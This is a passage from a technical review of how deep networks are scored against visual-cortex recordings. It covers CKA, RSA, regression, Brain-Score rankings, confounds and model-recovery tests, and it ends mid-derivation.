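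Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no fitted mapping either. After subtracting the mean from each column of $X$ and $Y$, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared covariances across images between every model unit and every neuron. The denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1. Han and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions, so agreement between the two measures isn't always independent confirmation.

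### What the scores ignore

Each of these scores stays the same under certain changes to a representation, so it can't detect those differences. A rotation replaces the units with mixtures of them while preserving every distance between patterns. Uniform rescaling multiplies all activity by the same number. An invertible linear transformation can also stretch some features and shrink others, as long as it doesn't reduce any to zero.

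| Score | Changes to the model's activity that leave it the same | Changes that can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | any invertible linear transformation | losing a feature that the neurons carry |
| Ridge regression or PLS | rotation | losing or greatly shrinking such a feature |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | rotation, uniform rescaling | stretching some features more than others |
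| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform rescaling | stretching some features more than others |

RSA based on correlations between patterns behaves slightly differently. It ignores how strong each image's pattern is overall, but a rotation can change it.

A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a brain area with two neurons responds to four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a chair indoors and a chair outdoors. The first neuron's response is 10 above its average for cats and 10 below for chairs. The second neuron's response is 1 above its average for indoor scenes and 1 below for outdoor scenes. Network P has both signals, each with a size of 1. Network Q has only the cat-or-chair signal.

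A linear mapping from P reproduces both neurons perfectly, while a mapping from Q reproduces one neuron and gives no information about the other, so P is clearly the better model by regression. But linear CKA gives P a score of 0.71 and Q a score of almost exactly 1, and RSA with Euclidean distances also ranks Q first. The cat-or-chair signal makes up about 99% of the variance in the brain area, so losing the other signal hardly affects Q's score on either measure. Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network.

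CKA reflects a real difference here. The brain area devotes far more of its activity to one distinction than to the other, P doesn't, and a stronger signal is easier to read in the presence of noise. Whether CKA is the right score depends on whether the question is which features a system has or how prominent they are. Han and colleagues cite earlier work by Kornblith and others, who argued that a similarity score should ignore rotations and uniform rescaling but not every invertible linear transformation. One reason to agree is that, with more units than images, a linear map can turn almost any layer into almost any other, so a score that ignored all such maps would barely distinguish between layers. Regression needs held-out images and a restricted fit for the same reason.

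Another limitation of regression is that it normally predicts neural responses from model features, but not the reverse. A network can have any number of features that no neuron shares, and the fit can give them weights near zero with little loss of accuracy. Later experiments address this by also predicting the model's features from neural responses, and by checking how well one animal's neurons predict another's.

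None of the scores depends on how a network produced its activity, so two networks that reach the same table $X$ by different operations get the same score, as the two sorting programs would have when their lists matched. Comparing several layers with several brain areas narrows the possibilities, because the network must then match at more than one stage.

### Brain-Score as a leaderboard

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced the platform in a preprint also called *Brain-Score*. According to MIT, it began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project there and is now a collaboration with EPFL, the Swiss institute where he is on the faculty. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) later argued that, by testing models against experiments from many laboratories at once, the platform would push researchers towards models that explain a whole domain, such as vision, instead of one dataset.

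A Brain-Score benchmark is a dataset together with a way of comparing a model with it. The benchmarks cover behaviour as well as neural recordings. The leaderboard on Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page ranks models by their average score over all the benchmarks, on the grounds that the best model of a domain should explain all the data. It also lists the separate scores. Anyone can submit a model. Submitters can run some of the benchmarks, which are public, on their own computers, but they must send the model to the website to have it scored on all of them.

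The choice of what goes into the average can affect which model ranks first. In 2019 the average had four parts: V4, IT, behaviour, and a timing test of whether a model predicted how long IT took to form a usable signal of each object's category. CORnet-S came first with 0.471. It is a recurrent network, which passes an area's output back through the same area, so its activity changes over time. It scored 0.25 on timing, which added about 0.06 to its average. Purely feedforward networks, which make a single pass from image to answer, scored 0 because they make no predictions about timing. Kubilius and colleagues say that CORnet-S was still one of the top models without this test, which is a weaker claim than saying it came first. There is a good argument for including timing, since brain responses unfold over time, but it is a little awkward that the people who built the winning model also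 chose what went into the average.

Equal weights don't give the parts equal influence on the overall score either. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found that behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variation in models' overall Brain-Scores, and neural scores for only 33.33%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the two overlap.) The scores that vary most between models have the most influence on a plain average, and the neural scores vary little. When Han and colleagues ran a varied set of trained networks through the platform, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. A high overall rank may therefore reflect behavioural scores more than a close match with neurons.

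The same 2024 comparison took 80 models with complete results on 69 measures and found an average correlation between the measures of only 0.198. It concluded that, if all the measures are sound, alignment with human perception has several dimensions and no single number captures it. Results also differ between brain areas. Among the Brain-Score models that Parthasarathy and colleagues plotted, those that recognised objects more accurately tended to predict human behaviour better. The trend was weaker for IT, and flat or slightly negative for V1 and V2.

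Model rankings change less with new recordings than with new kinds of images. When Kubilius and colleagues tested the same models on IT recordings from other monkeys that had seen some of the same pictures, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.87. With new monkeys and very different photographs, the correlation fell to 0.57. Some benchmarks use few neurons. BERG, a software tool that uses Brain-Score models to simulate brain responses, lists 102 neurons for the public V1 benchmark it uses, 103 for V2 and 88 for V4.

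The platform has grown a lot since then. Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories* lists more than 100 benchmarks and a code change as recent as June 2026, and BERG supports hundreds of the vision models. MIT reports that the platform now covers language too. Newer alternatives include *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a Stanford framework with more than 60 architectures for images, video and language.

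Huang and colleagues report that a vision transformer with 86 million parameters topped the neural leaderboard in 2026. They applied the same IT calculation to seven architectures, including this one, and the highest and lowest scores differed by only 0.074.

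## What can raise a score besides shared computation

A score depends partly on how varied the network's activity is, whether anyone tuned or selected the network to score well, which measure the researcher used, and which images the animal saw. These factors complicate the second of the five assumptions, that a score tracks how similar two representations are. When scores are as close as those of Huang and colleagues' seven architectures, a small advantage unrelated to how a network processes images could change the ranking.

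### The number of independent directions

A layer with 1,000 units may have far fewer than 1,000 independent signals. If all its units rise and fall together, a linear mapping has only one signal from which to predict every neuron. If they vary independently, the mapping can combine them in many more ways, and some combination is more likely to resemble any given neuron. A common measure of this variety is effective dimensionality:

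$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the layer's activity along its $i$-th principal component. The components are independent directions of variation, ordered from strongest to weakest. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ED is 10. If one component has nearly all the variance, the ED is close to 1, however many units the layer has.

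*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) measured the effective dimensionality (ED) of 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks and scored each layer against inferior temporal cortex (IT) with Brain-Score's procedure. Layers with higher ED predicted IT better. This was also true among layers at the same depth, and separately among untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks. The trend was weaker in lower visual areas and absent in macaque V1.

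Overfitting probably doesn't explain why high-dimensional networks scored higher, because the scores came from held-out images and RSA, which involves no fitting, showed the same trend. Elmoznino and Bonner regard high dimensionality as a real benefit, partly because the high-dimensional networks also learned new object categories better from 50 examples each.

Elmoznino and Bonner simulated a brain and many models, drawing the features of each from one large pool. When the models differed a lot in dimensionality, those with many features tended to predict the brain well simply because they were more likely to include the features it used. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that high-dimensional networks should then predict better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. A network could therefore score highly by having a very broad collection of features, most of which the brain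 lacks.

Some studies don't find this trend. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) analysed 516 layers from 32 networks and found no strong correlation between ED and prediction error. An earlier preprint by Conwell and colleagues, which covered a very diverse set of trained networks, didn't find one either.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure effective dimensionality (ED). Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature over all positions in the image before calculating ED, so their figure reflects the variety of features, not their locations. Their trend weakened without this averaging. They also warn against comparing ED across architectures, because some architectures stretch or shrink directions of activity without changing what the network has learned. That warning is a reasonable reply to the negative results, but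 it limits the claim to families of similar networks. Dimensionality may explain why one ResNet scores higher than another, but it is a much less certain explanation for rankings that mix many architectures.

### Two sources of prediction error

Canatar and colleagues also worked out why dimensionality alone can't settle the matter. They used a theory of regression error, developed with methods from statistical physics, which splits the error into a contribution from each direction of the network's activity:

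$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) \propto \frac{1}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

$E(p)$ is the share of the neural variance that the mapping fails to predict after a fit on $p$ images. The alignment coefficient $W_i$ is the share of the neural variance that lies along the network's $i$-th direction, and $E_i(p)$ is the fraction of that share still unpredicted. $E_i(p)$ falls faster for directions with a large eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, along which the network's activity varies strongly. The constant $\kappa$ is the same for every direction. A network scores well if most of the neural variance lies along its strong directions, because a fit captures those with few images.

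Suppose that a network has a strong direction and a weak one, and that the fit leaves 10% of the neural variance unpredicted along the strong direction and 70% along the weak one. If 80% of the neural variance lies along the strong direction, the total error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. If only 20% does, the error is 0.58. Another network, with two equally strong directions, might leave 40% unpredicted along each, which gives an error of 0.40 in both cases. Spreading activity evenly therefore reduces the error when little of the neural variance lies along a network's strong directions, and increases it when most of the variance does.

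Eigenvalues and alignment coefficients can vary separately, so Canatar and colleagues combined the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet-50 with the alignment coefficients of an untrained one, and the reverse, and calculated the error that each combination would give in IT. The error was low whenever the alignment coefficients came from the trained network, and swapping the eigenvalues made little difference. This is good evidence for the goal-driven approach, because controlling for the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) removed almost none of the advantage that training had given this network in IT.

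Early layers predicted V1 best, as the anatomy would suggest. But when Canatar and colleagues swapped eigenvalues and alignment with V1 between the first and last layers of each network, nearly all of the early layers' advantage came from their eigenvalues, which depend only on the network and the images, and hardly any came from alignment. The V1 recordings used 135 pictures of textures, for which activity is more evenly spread in early layers than in late ones. The IT recordings used 3,200 pictures of objects, for which activity is more evenly spread in late layers. So the match between early layers and V1, which people often cite as a sign of a shared hierarchy, may partly reflect the choice of pictures. The V1 dataset is small and the theory fits the V1 data less closely than the IT data, so the result needs repeating with more images.

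The decomposition also shows differences between networks with similar scores. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make it misclassify them, left the error in V2, V4 and IT almost unchanged but concentrated it in fewer directions than in the ordinary network. The ranking can also depend on how many images are used in the fit. One layer of a ResNet-18 had the lowest error in IT with few fitting images and the highest with many.

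### Raising the score directly

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how much a high similarity score guarantees by producing high scores without a vision model. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a set of neural recordings and adjusted the numbers step by step to increase the score. During this process, they tested whether a simple decoder could read the variables of the animal's task from the synthetic data as well as from the recordings. The recordings came from five experiments on monkeys. The task variable was the category of an object in one experiment, and whether the animal had to attend to colour or to motion in two others.

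For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, CKA and unpenalised regression without held-out data rose close to 1 while the decoder still did worse on the synthetic data than on the real recordings. Even with the usual safeguards, a ridge penalty and testing on held-out conditions, some penalty strengths allowed scores near 1 without the full task information.

Cloos and colleagues traced CKA's problem to the way it weights components. If noise of equal variance replaces component $k$ of a dataset, the CKA between the original and the altered version is roughly

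$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

CKA squares the variances of the components, so weak components count for very little. If one component has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, destroying the weaker one lowers CKA only to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Normalised Bures similarity, a related measure that doesn't square the variances, falls to 0.90. Angular Procrustes rotates one set of activity to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle. It was more sensitive to weak components than CKA, and in the frontal eye field data a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

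Defenders of the method can fairly reply that nobody builds a goal-driven model by adjusting random numbers to match recordings. The experiment shows that a high score can occur without the task information, but not how often this happens in networks trained on photographs. A network that names objects accurately must contain information about their categories, whatever its CKA. Decoding the task variables from the model is still an easy extra check, and Cloos and colleagues show that no single threshold for a "good" score would make it unnecessary. In one dataset, an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to indicate that most of the task information was present, while another required a score above 0.8.

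Still, some real models are partly fitted to the score. The score was used to decide when to stop training CORnet-S, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks whose training objective included CKA with neural data. Choosing the highest-scoring of many models or layers is a weaker form of fitting. The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that the field never agreed on what makes a model good, adopted neural predictivity as a substitute, and then overfitted to it.

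A simple remedy for selection is to select on one set of data and score on another. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) chose each model's best layer using one set of videos and reported its score on a separate set. This removes the benefit of picking a layer that happened to suit the test data. It doesn't help if researchers across the field have spent years choosing architectures that do well on the same few recordings.

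### When measures disagree

The same study by Höfling and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the measure. They compared 47 image and video models with functional MRI recordings from ten people who watched short video clips. By linear prediction, the best models predicted brain activity at least as well as one person's activity predicted another's in almost every visual area, which left nothing more to explain by that measure. RSA, applied to the same models, people and videos, showed no sign that the models had reached this limit.

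V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised video models, did have the highest overall score on both measures. But Höfling and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2024) as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently. When Cloos and colleagues compared small recurrent networks with recordings from two areas at the front of the monkey brain, different measures disagreed about which networks were closest to the recordings and whether most of them beat simple baselines.

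The average correlation of 0.198 in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* is limited evidence on this point. The paper's 69 metrics differ in their images, recordings and behavioural tests as well as in how they calculate similarity, so we can't attribute the low figure to the calculations alone. The paper does illustrate how averaging such different metrics can affect model rankings. The two models at the top of Brain-Score at the time were only 71st and 75th on the neural scores. Ranking the models on each metric and averaging the ranks produced an order that correlated at only 0.47 with the official one.

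Some disagreement between measures is legitimate because they test different things. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that prediction runs in one direction only, whereas RSA, CKA and Procrustes treat both systems alike. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends using several measures together for this reason. This is sensible advice, but a researcher whose measures conflict still has to decide which one is relevant to the claim.

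Behaviour could help with that decision. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures and found that Procrustes and linear CKA were best at separating trained from untrained networks and agreed best with how the networks behaved. Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists favour, agreed only moderately with behaviour. CKA's high ranking is a little surprising because it did poorly in the work by Cloos and colleagues. The difference is probably because training puts much of what a network needs for its task into its strongest components, so a measure that mostly reflects those components will usually do well but will fail when the task depends on a weak one.

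Another option is to choose the mapping by comparing animals with each other. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the strictest class of mappings that can still accurately map one animal's neural responses to another's. The choice then depends on data rather than on a laboratory's usual practice.

CKA can also be high for unrelated data when there are more units than images, which is normal in this field. For two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with $n$ images and $m$ units, linear CKA is about $m/(m+n)$, so with 100 images and 10,000 units it is 0.99. This happens because, with so many units, each image's pattern is strongly related to itself and nearly unrelated to the others in both tables. The standard correction leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, which brings the expected score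 for unrelated tables down to about zero. A high CKA from a small set of images therefore means little unless the researchers used the corrected version.

### Confounded images and familiar objects

Even a good measure can mislead if the images are badly chosen. For example, one system might group pictures by shape and another by surface texture. If the images show a dog, a wolf, a car and a lorry, both systems treat the two furry animals as similar and the two shiny vehicles as similar, so RSA gives them a high score. Adding a toy car covered in fur would distinguish the systems, because the first would group it with the vehicles and the second with the animals.

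*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (DNN stands for deep neural network) demonstrates this effect in simulations. Systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways got high RSA scores when the images had what the paper calls second-order confounds, where pictures similar in one feature were also similar in another. The paper argues that such confounds are probably present in the image sets researchers already use, and recommends deliberately altering images to break the link between features. The random backgrounds in the macaque experiments break the link between background and object identity, but not the one between each object's shape and texture.

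Regression has the same weakness, since a mapping can use any feature that happens to vary with the one the neurons prefer. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on Brain-Score's IT data to test which visual features drive the predictions. They concluded that how well a network predicts IT activity is not a good measure of how closely it aligns with IT.

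According to Elmoznino and Bonner, the 3,200 pictures behind those IT data show only 64 objects, with about 50 pictures of each. Brain-Score assigns pictures to its ten folds at random, so about 45 pictures of each object help to fit the mapping and the other five test it. Because the test pictures show the same objects as the pictures used for fitting, a mapping that had learned little more than the average response to each object could still predict some of the differences between test pictures.

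Object familiarity probably matters more in IT than in V4, where Yamins and colleagues found that knowing the category explained almost nothing. It also can't account for everything a good model predicts, because the pictures of an object differ in position, size, pose and background, and an average response contains none of that variation. Researchers can check how much familiar objects contribute by putting all the pictures of an object in either the training set or the test set, or by subtracting each object's average response before scoring. The drop in the score would directly estimate how much the mapping had relied on recognising objects from the training set.

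## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether the highest-scoring network is also the right one. Researchers can instead test the method on a system they do understand. They record from that system as they would from a brain, run the usual analysis and see whether it gives the correct answer.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip whose design is known, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it loaded three video games, including Donkey Kong. In one test, they disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, but the rest each affected only one or two. Those that affected only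 Donkey Kong do simple jobs, such as adding, that happened to matter for that game, though a neuroscientist might conclude from the test that they are specific to it.

Although the recordings were complete and noise-free, the analyses found plenty of structure but came nowhere near explaining the chip as well as an engineering student could. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from a chip to a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks make a better test bed because their units combine inputs roughly as neurons do and researchers can observe and alter every unit. She proposes that an analysis fully succeeds only if it suggests a new experiment on the network and that experiment confirms the insight.

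### Putting a network in the brain's place

Han and colleagues applied this kind of test to brain-response matching because the networks they ran through Brain-Score had scored almost the same in V2, V4 and IT. V1 was the only area with a clear winner, a family of networks called VOneNets that were designed with known properties of V1 built in.

Either the tied architectures were equally good models of the brain, or the score couldn't distinguish them. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that tied scores hide differences. It compared trained and untrained versions of the same architecture that predicted brain responses about equally well, and measured how much of each dimension of the repeatable response each version recovered. In 23 of 29 pairs, the two versions differed by more than a threshold that only a tenth of equally accurate pairs of human brains exceeded.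 The trained version did better in 21 of them.

To find out what the score can distinguish, Han and colleagues used six candidate networks:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional
- CORnet-S, which is recurrent
- ViT-B/32, a vision transformer
- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternates between combining information across patches of the image and across features

Each architecture was used in turn as the target, in place of the brain. One of the candidates had the same architecture and training images as the target but different random starting weights. The Mixer was the exception, with identical networks as target and candidate. Han and colleagues showed all the networks the 3,200 object pictures from Brain-Score's IT benchmark and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer as simulated neurons. They scored every candidate against each target layer by ridge regression, using the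 candidate's best layer, and by CKA.

These conditions are much easier than a real experiment. The targets have no noise, and the right architecture is always among the candidates. The sample of 3,000 units is also generous. Han and colleagues say that recordings typically cover a few hundred sites across the visual areas, while V1 alone has about 35 million neurons. They estimate that equivalent coverage of a network would be 1 to 200 units per layer. Identifying the target under these conditions wouldn't guarantee success with a brain, but failing to identify it would leave little reason to expect such success.

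### How often the right architecture won

With regression, the right architecture scored highest for most target layers, well above the one in six expected from random guessing. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored highest. In many other cases the right one's lead was too small to be statistically significant, which is surprising when one of the candidates is a near-copy of the target.

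The most awkward mistake was that CORnet-S, a recurrent network, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18. ResNet18 is purely feedforward, so anyone who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that it has recurrent connections. Neuroscientists have made this kind of inference about the brain. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Kar and others argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted its responses better.

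One could argue that the score may reflect a real similarity in computation, even if it pointed to the wrong architecture. A ResNet passes activity through a series of blocks that each adjust their input, and a recurrent network does much the same by using one block several times. Han and colleagues reply that this equivalence applies to ResNets that reuse the same weights in each block, which ResNet18 doesn't. Their reply seems right about the architecture, but it doesn't settle how similar the two computations are, because the right answer in this experiment was known only for the architecture.

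CKA did better than regression. The right architecture scored highest for every target tested, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high, even when the target was an exact copy of the Mixer. When Han and colleagues used all the units in each layer instead of 3,000, the right architecture scored highest by a significant margin. They suggest that this condition is closer to human imaging than to electrode recordings, because functional MRI covers whole brain areas. But a voxel averages over many neurons, while the simulation used the response of each unit separately.

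### Which images separate the candidates

To measure how clearly the right model stands out, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the candidate with the target's architecture, and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. An index of zero means the right candidate scores no better than the average wrong one.

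The index can be positive even when a wrong candidate scores highest. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.80, one wrong candidate scores 0.85 and the other four score 0.50 each. The wrong candidates average 0.57, so the index is 0.17, well above zero, but a wrong network would rank first on a leaderboard. The index is therefore better for comparing experimental conditions than for judging whether a ranking is correct.

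Han and colleagues used it to compare four sets of images: the 3,200 object pictures, 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, 3,000 images from the web, and the 135 textures and noise images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. The index was lowest for the textures and noise with every target, even in early layers, where one might expect simple textures to work best. It also rose with layer depth. The web images did at least as well as the ImageNet photographs, although all the targets had been trained on ImageNet. The test images therefore don't have to come from the training set.

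Han and colleagues conclude that more natural images would make identification more reliable. They may well be right, but the texture set also had far fewer images. With their five-fold procedure, each regression trained on about 108 texture images, compared with 2,400 ImageNet photographs. A small set also inflates uncorrected CKA, the version they give. Two unrelated random tables with 135 images and 3,000 units each would score about 0.96. Real network activity is less random, but the same bias would push all the candidates' scores towards 1 and the index towards zero. Testing 135 natural photographs would show how much of the difference comes from the kind of image.

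This matters most for claims about V1 and V2, the areas that Brain-Score tested with the textures. A large enough difference can still appear with such images, as the VOneNets' clear lead in V1 shows.

### When only relatives of the target are available

No candidate model will ever have exactly the brain's architecture. Neuroscientists usually ask a broader question, such as whether the visual system works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. A useful score should favour the right family of models even if the candidates differ from the target in depth and other details.

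Han and colleagues tested this with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers, using ImageNet photographs to give the method its best chance. The targets were two convolutional networks, VGG13 and ResNet34, and one transformer, ViT-L/16. They left each target's own architecture out of the candidates, then counted the layers in which the two families' average scores did not differ significantly:

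| Target | Layers with no significant difference, CKA | Layers with no significant difference, regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 | 1 |

The study lists 12 layers for VGG13, 18 for ResNet34 and 24 for ViT-L/16, so the averages differed in most layers. But scores varied so much within each family that the families overlapped almost everywhere. A researcher who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could have reached either conclusion, depending on which two they picked. This is a practical problem because many papers compare only a few models.

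The contravariance principle could also explain the overlap, and the experiment doesn't rule it out. If that explanation is correct, the claim that a high-scoring network shares a computation with the brain would still hold, but the score couldn't be used to decide between convolution and attention, the operation that distinguishes transformers.

AlexNet's regression scores against the macaque recordings were as high as its scores against another AlexNet, or slightly higher, and other networks showed the same pattern. AlexNet's score might therefore look much the same if the brain really were an AlexNet, which nobody thinks it is. Han and colleagues take the result as a sign that neural predictivity may be near the limit of its ability to identify a system.

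The two scores have different targets, and some targets are easier to predict than others, so the scores don't show that AlexNet resembles the brain as closely as it resembles its twin. Brain-Score also corrects for noise, and an electrode site may combine the spikes of several neurons, which could make its responses smoother and easier to fit than a single unit's. Still, a score at this level is no evidence that the architecture is right, because the right architecture and the wrong one can both reach it.

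Han and colleagues also see reasons for optimism in their results. Regression and CKA identify most targets, and they do better in deeper layers. More complete recordings and more natural images should help. Han and colleagues also recommend designing images to separate two hypotheses. For instance, a network with only local connections and one with connections across the whole image should differ in how distant parts of a picture affect each other's processing. Because several architectures are close in the rankings, Han and colleagues think anatomists will have to check the wiring independently.

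### Adding realistic noise

Han and colleagues deliberately left out noise. Avitan and Golan (2025) included it in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, but they simulated people's choices instead of neural recordings. They used a public dataset in which people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The dataset covers 1,854 photographs, and they used about 4.5 million of its judgments to fit the models.

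A network can do the same task by finding the two most similar photographs and rejecting the third. Avitan and Golan took the activity of each network's final representational layer, transformed it with a matrix of fitted weights $W$, and calculated the similarity $S$ of each pair of images. The probability of choosing image $a$ from the set $a$, $b$ and $c$ is then

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

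The more alike $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely the model is to choose $a$. The temperature $T$ sets how random the choices are. On this task, one person's choice matches the majority of the others only 67.8% of the time, and Avitan and Golan set each model's $T$ to give the same amount of disagreement.

Their test had four steps:

1. Fit each of 20 networks to the human judgments.
2. Choose one fitted network and use it to generate artificial judgments for new sets of photographs.
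3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial judgments from scratch, including the one that generated them.
4. Check whether the generating network best predicts judgments about photographs left out of the fit.

Each of the 20 networks generated the data 30 times, giving 600 runs for each size of dataset. With a few thousand training judgments, the method identified the right network in less than 20% of runs. With 100,000, which is typical of a smaller experiment, it did so in less than half. Accuracy kept improving with more data but stayed below 80% even with 4.2 million judgments. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the score contains a lot of information about which network generated the data. Accuracy below 80% is still poor, though, given that the right network was always among the candidates and the largest dataset was far bigger than most experiments could collect.

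The rate also depends on the competing candidates, and with 30 of them it levelled off near 70%. The method did little better on broader questions. It was right 70.3% of the time about whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer, and 73.7% of the time about whether the network had learned from labels, from images alone or from images paired with text.

### The cost of a flexible fit

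The fitted matrix $W$ is probably the main reason quite different networks give similar answers, because it has more than a million adjustable weights for a layer with 1,024 units. Avitan and Golan therefore tried stricter versions, including one that can only strengthen or weaken each unit and one with no fitting. The figures below show how accurately the 20 networks predicted the real human judgments, where guessing would give 33.3%. The averages are calculated from the accuracies that Avitan and Golan list for each network.

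| Fitted transformation | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 36.9% to 53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 49.4% | 39.9% to 55.8% |
| Full matrix | 55.5% | 50.7% to 59.6% |

Fitting raised the average by about 12 percentage points and roughly halved the gap between the best and worst networks. With the full matrix, no network was significantly better than all the others. When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test at each level of flexibility, more flexible fits predicted better but made the source harder to identify.

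Neither end of this trade-off is obviously right. With no fitting, a network could score worse than its rivals just because it has the right features in the wrong proportions, as Storrs and colleagues found when they reweighted features to match human IT. With a full matrix of fitted weights, the fitting itself may create much of the similarity. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights, by keeping only its 500 strongest components, didn't improve recovery, so the problem isn't just that bigger layers get more weights.

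One network, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained to match images with text as part of its CLIP project, repeatedly came first by mistake on data that other networks had generated. It also best predicted the real human judgments, but that result is weaker evidence than it seems, because this network tends to come first even when it is the wrong answer.

Avitan and Golan think that the fit to human data explains much of this. Fitting moved all the networks towards a similar, more human-like arrangement of the images. The CLIP network was already close to that arrangement and changed the least. Networks that had to change a lot were harder to recover from their own data, as were networks whose activity was spread over many dimensions after fitting. The dimensionality of the competing candidate had no significant effect, which is inconsistent with the simple explanation that high-dimensional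 networks win because they can predict anything. These findings are correlations across only 20 networks.

We can't assume the exact percentages hold for brains. A neural recording gives continuous responses at many sites, which may separate models better than a choice among three pictures, and Avitan and Golan say they can't infer how severe the trade-off is for neural data. They also cite Schütt and colleagues, who used RSA without a flexible fit and correctly told cortical areas apart in realistic, noisy recordings. But nobody can include the true model of the brain among the candidates, so even a perfect recovery rate would only show that the method can pick the true model when it is one of the options.

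### A simulated fish

In the newest test, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) looked further inside the winning model. They used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. Knowing every connection in its circuit, they tried to recover the circuit from the activity of 36 units. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs to predict that activity, keeping those with the smallest errors. Unlike goal-driven models, these programs were fitted directly to the recordings.

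The best program predicted new recordings of familiar stimuli with almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods. Its predictions got much worse when the stripes moved in a combination that wasn't in its training data. It also had the wrong mechanism. In the real circuit, a group of later visual neurons depends on signals from an earlier group. The program made little use of those signals and relied instead on nonexistent connections among the later neurons.

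Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed but not their strengths. The new best model predicted the unfamiliar stimulus well. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and roughly how strong they were, with an error more than 30 times smaller than the previous best model's. In another test, they withheld the visual input, and even the true circuit predicted activity worse than a baseline that used only average past activity, because the circuit's own activity died away without input.

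The simulation was small and noise-free, and Lueckmann and colleagues could observe all the units they wanted to explain. No comparable wiring diagram exists for the primate ventral stream. But visual neuroscientists can already follow another of the group's recommendations and judge models mainly on kinds of stimuli not used in the fit. Brain-Score falls far short of this because it randomly splits pictures of the same 64 objects between fitting and testing.

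## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

The third assumption is that similar representations mean similar computations. Even a score that always identified the right architecture would not establish this. Researchers can test the assumption by changing a network's internals while keeping its outputs fixed, then checking whether the scores change. For the simplest networks, this takes only a few lines of algebra.

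### Rewriting a linear network

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activity $h = W_1x$, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get the output $y = W_2h$. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, $A^{-1}$, undoes its effect. Then

$$y = W_2W_1x = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x$$

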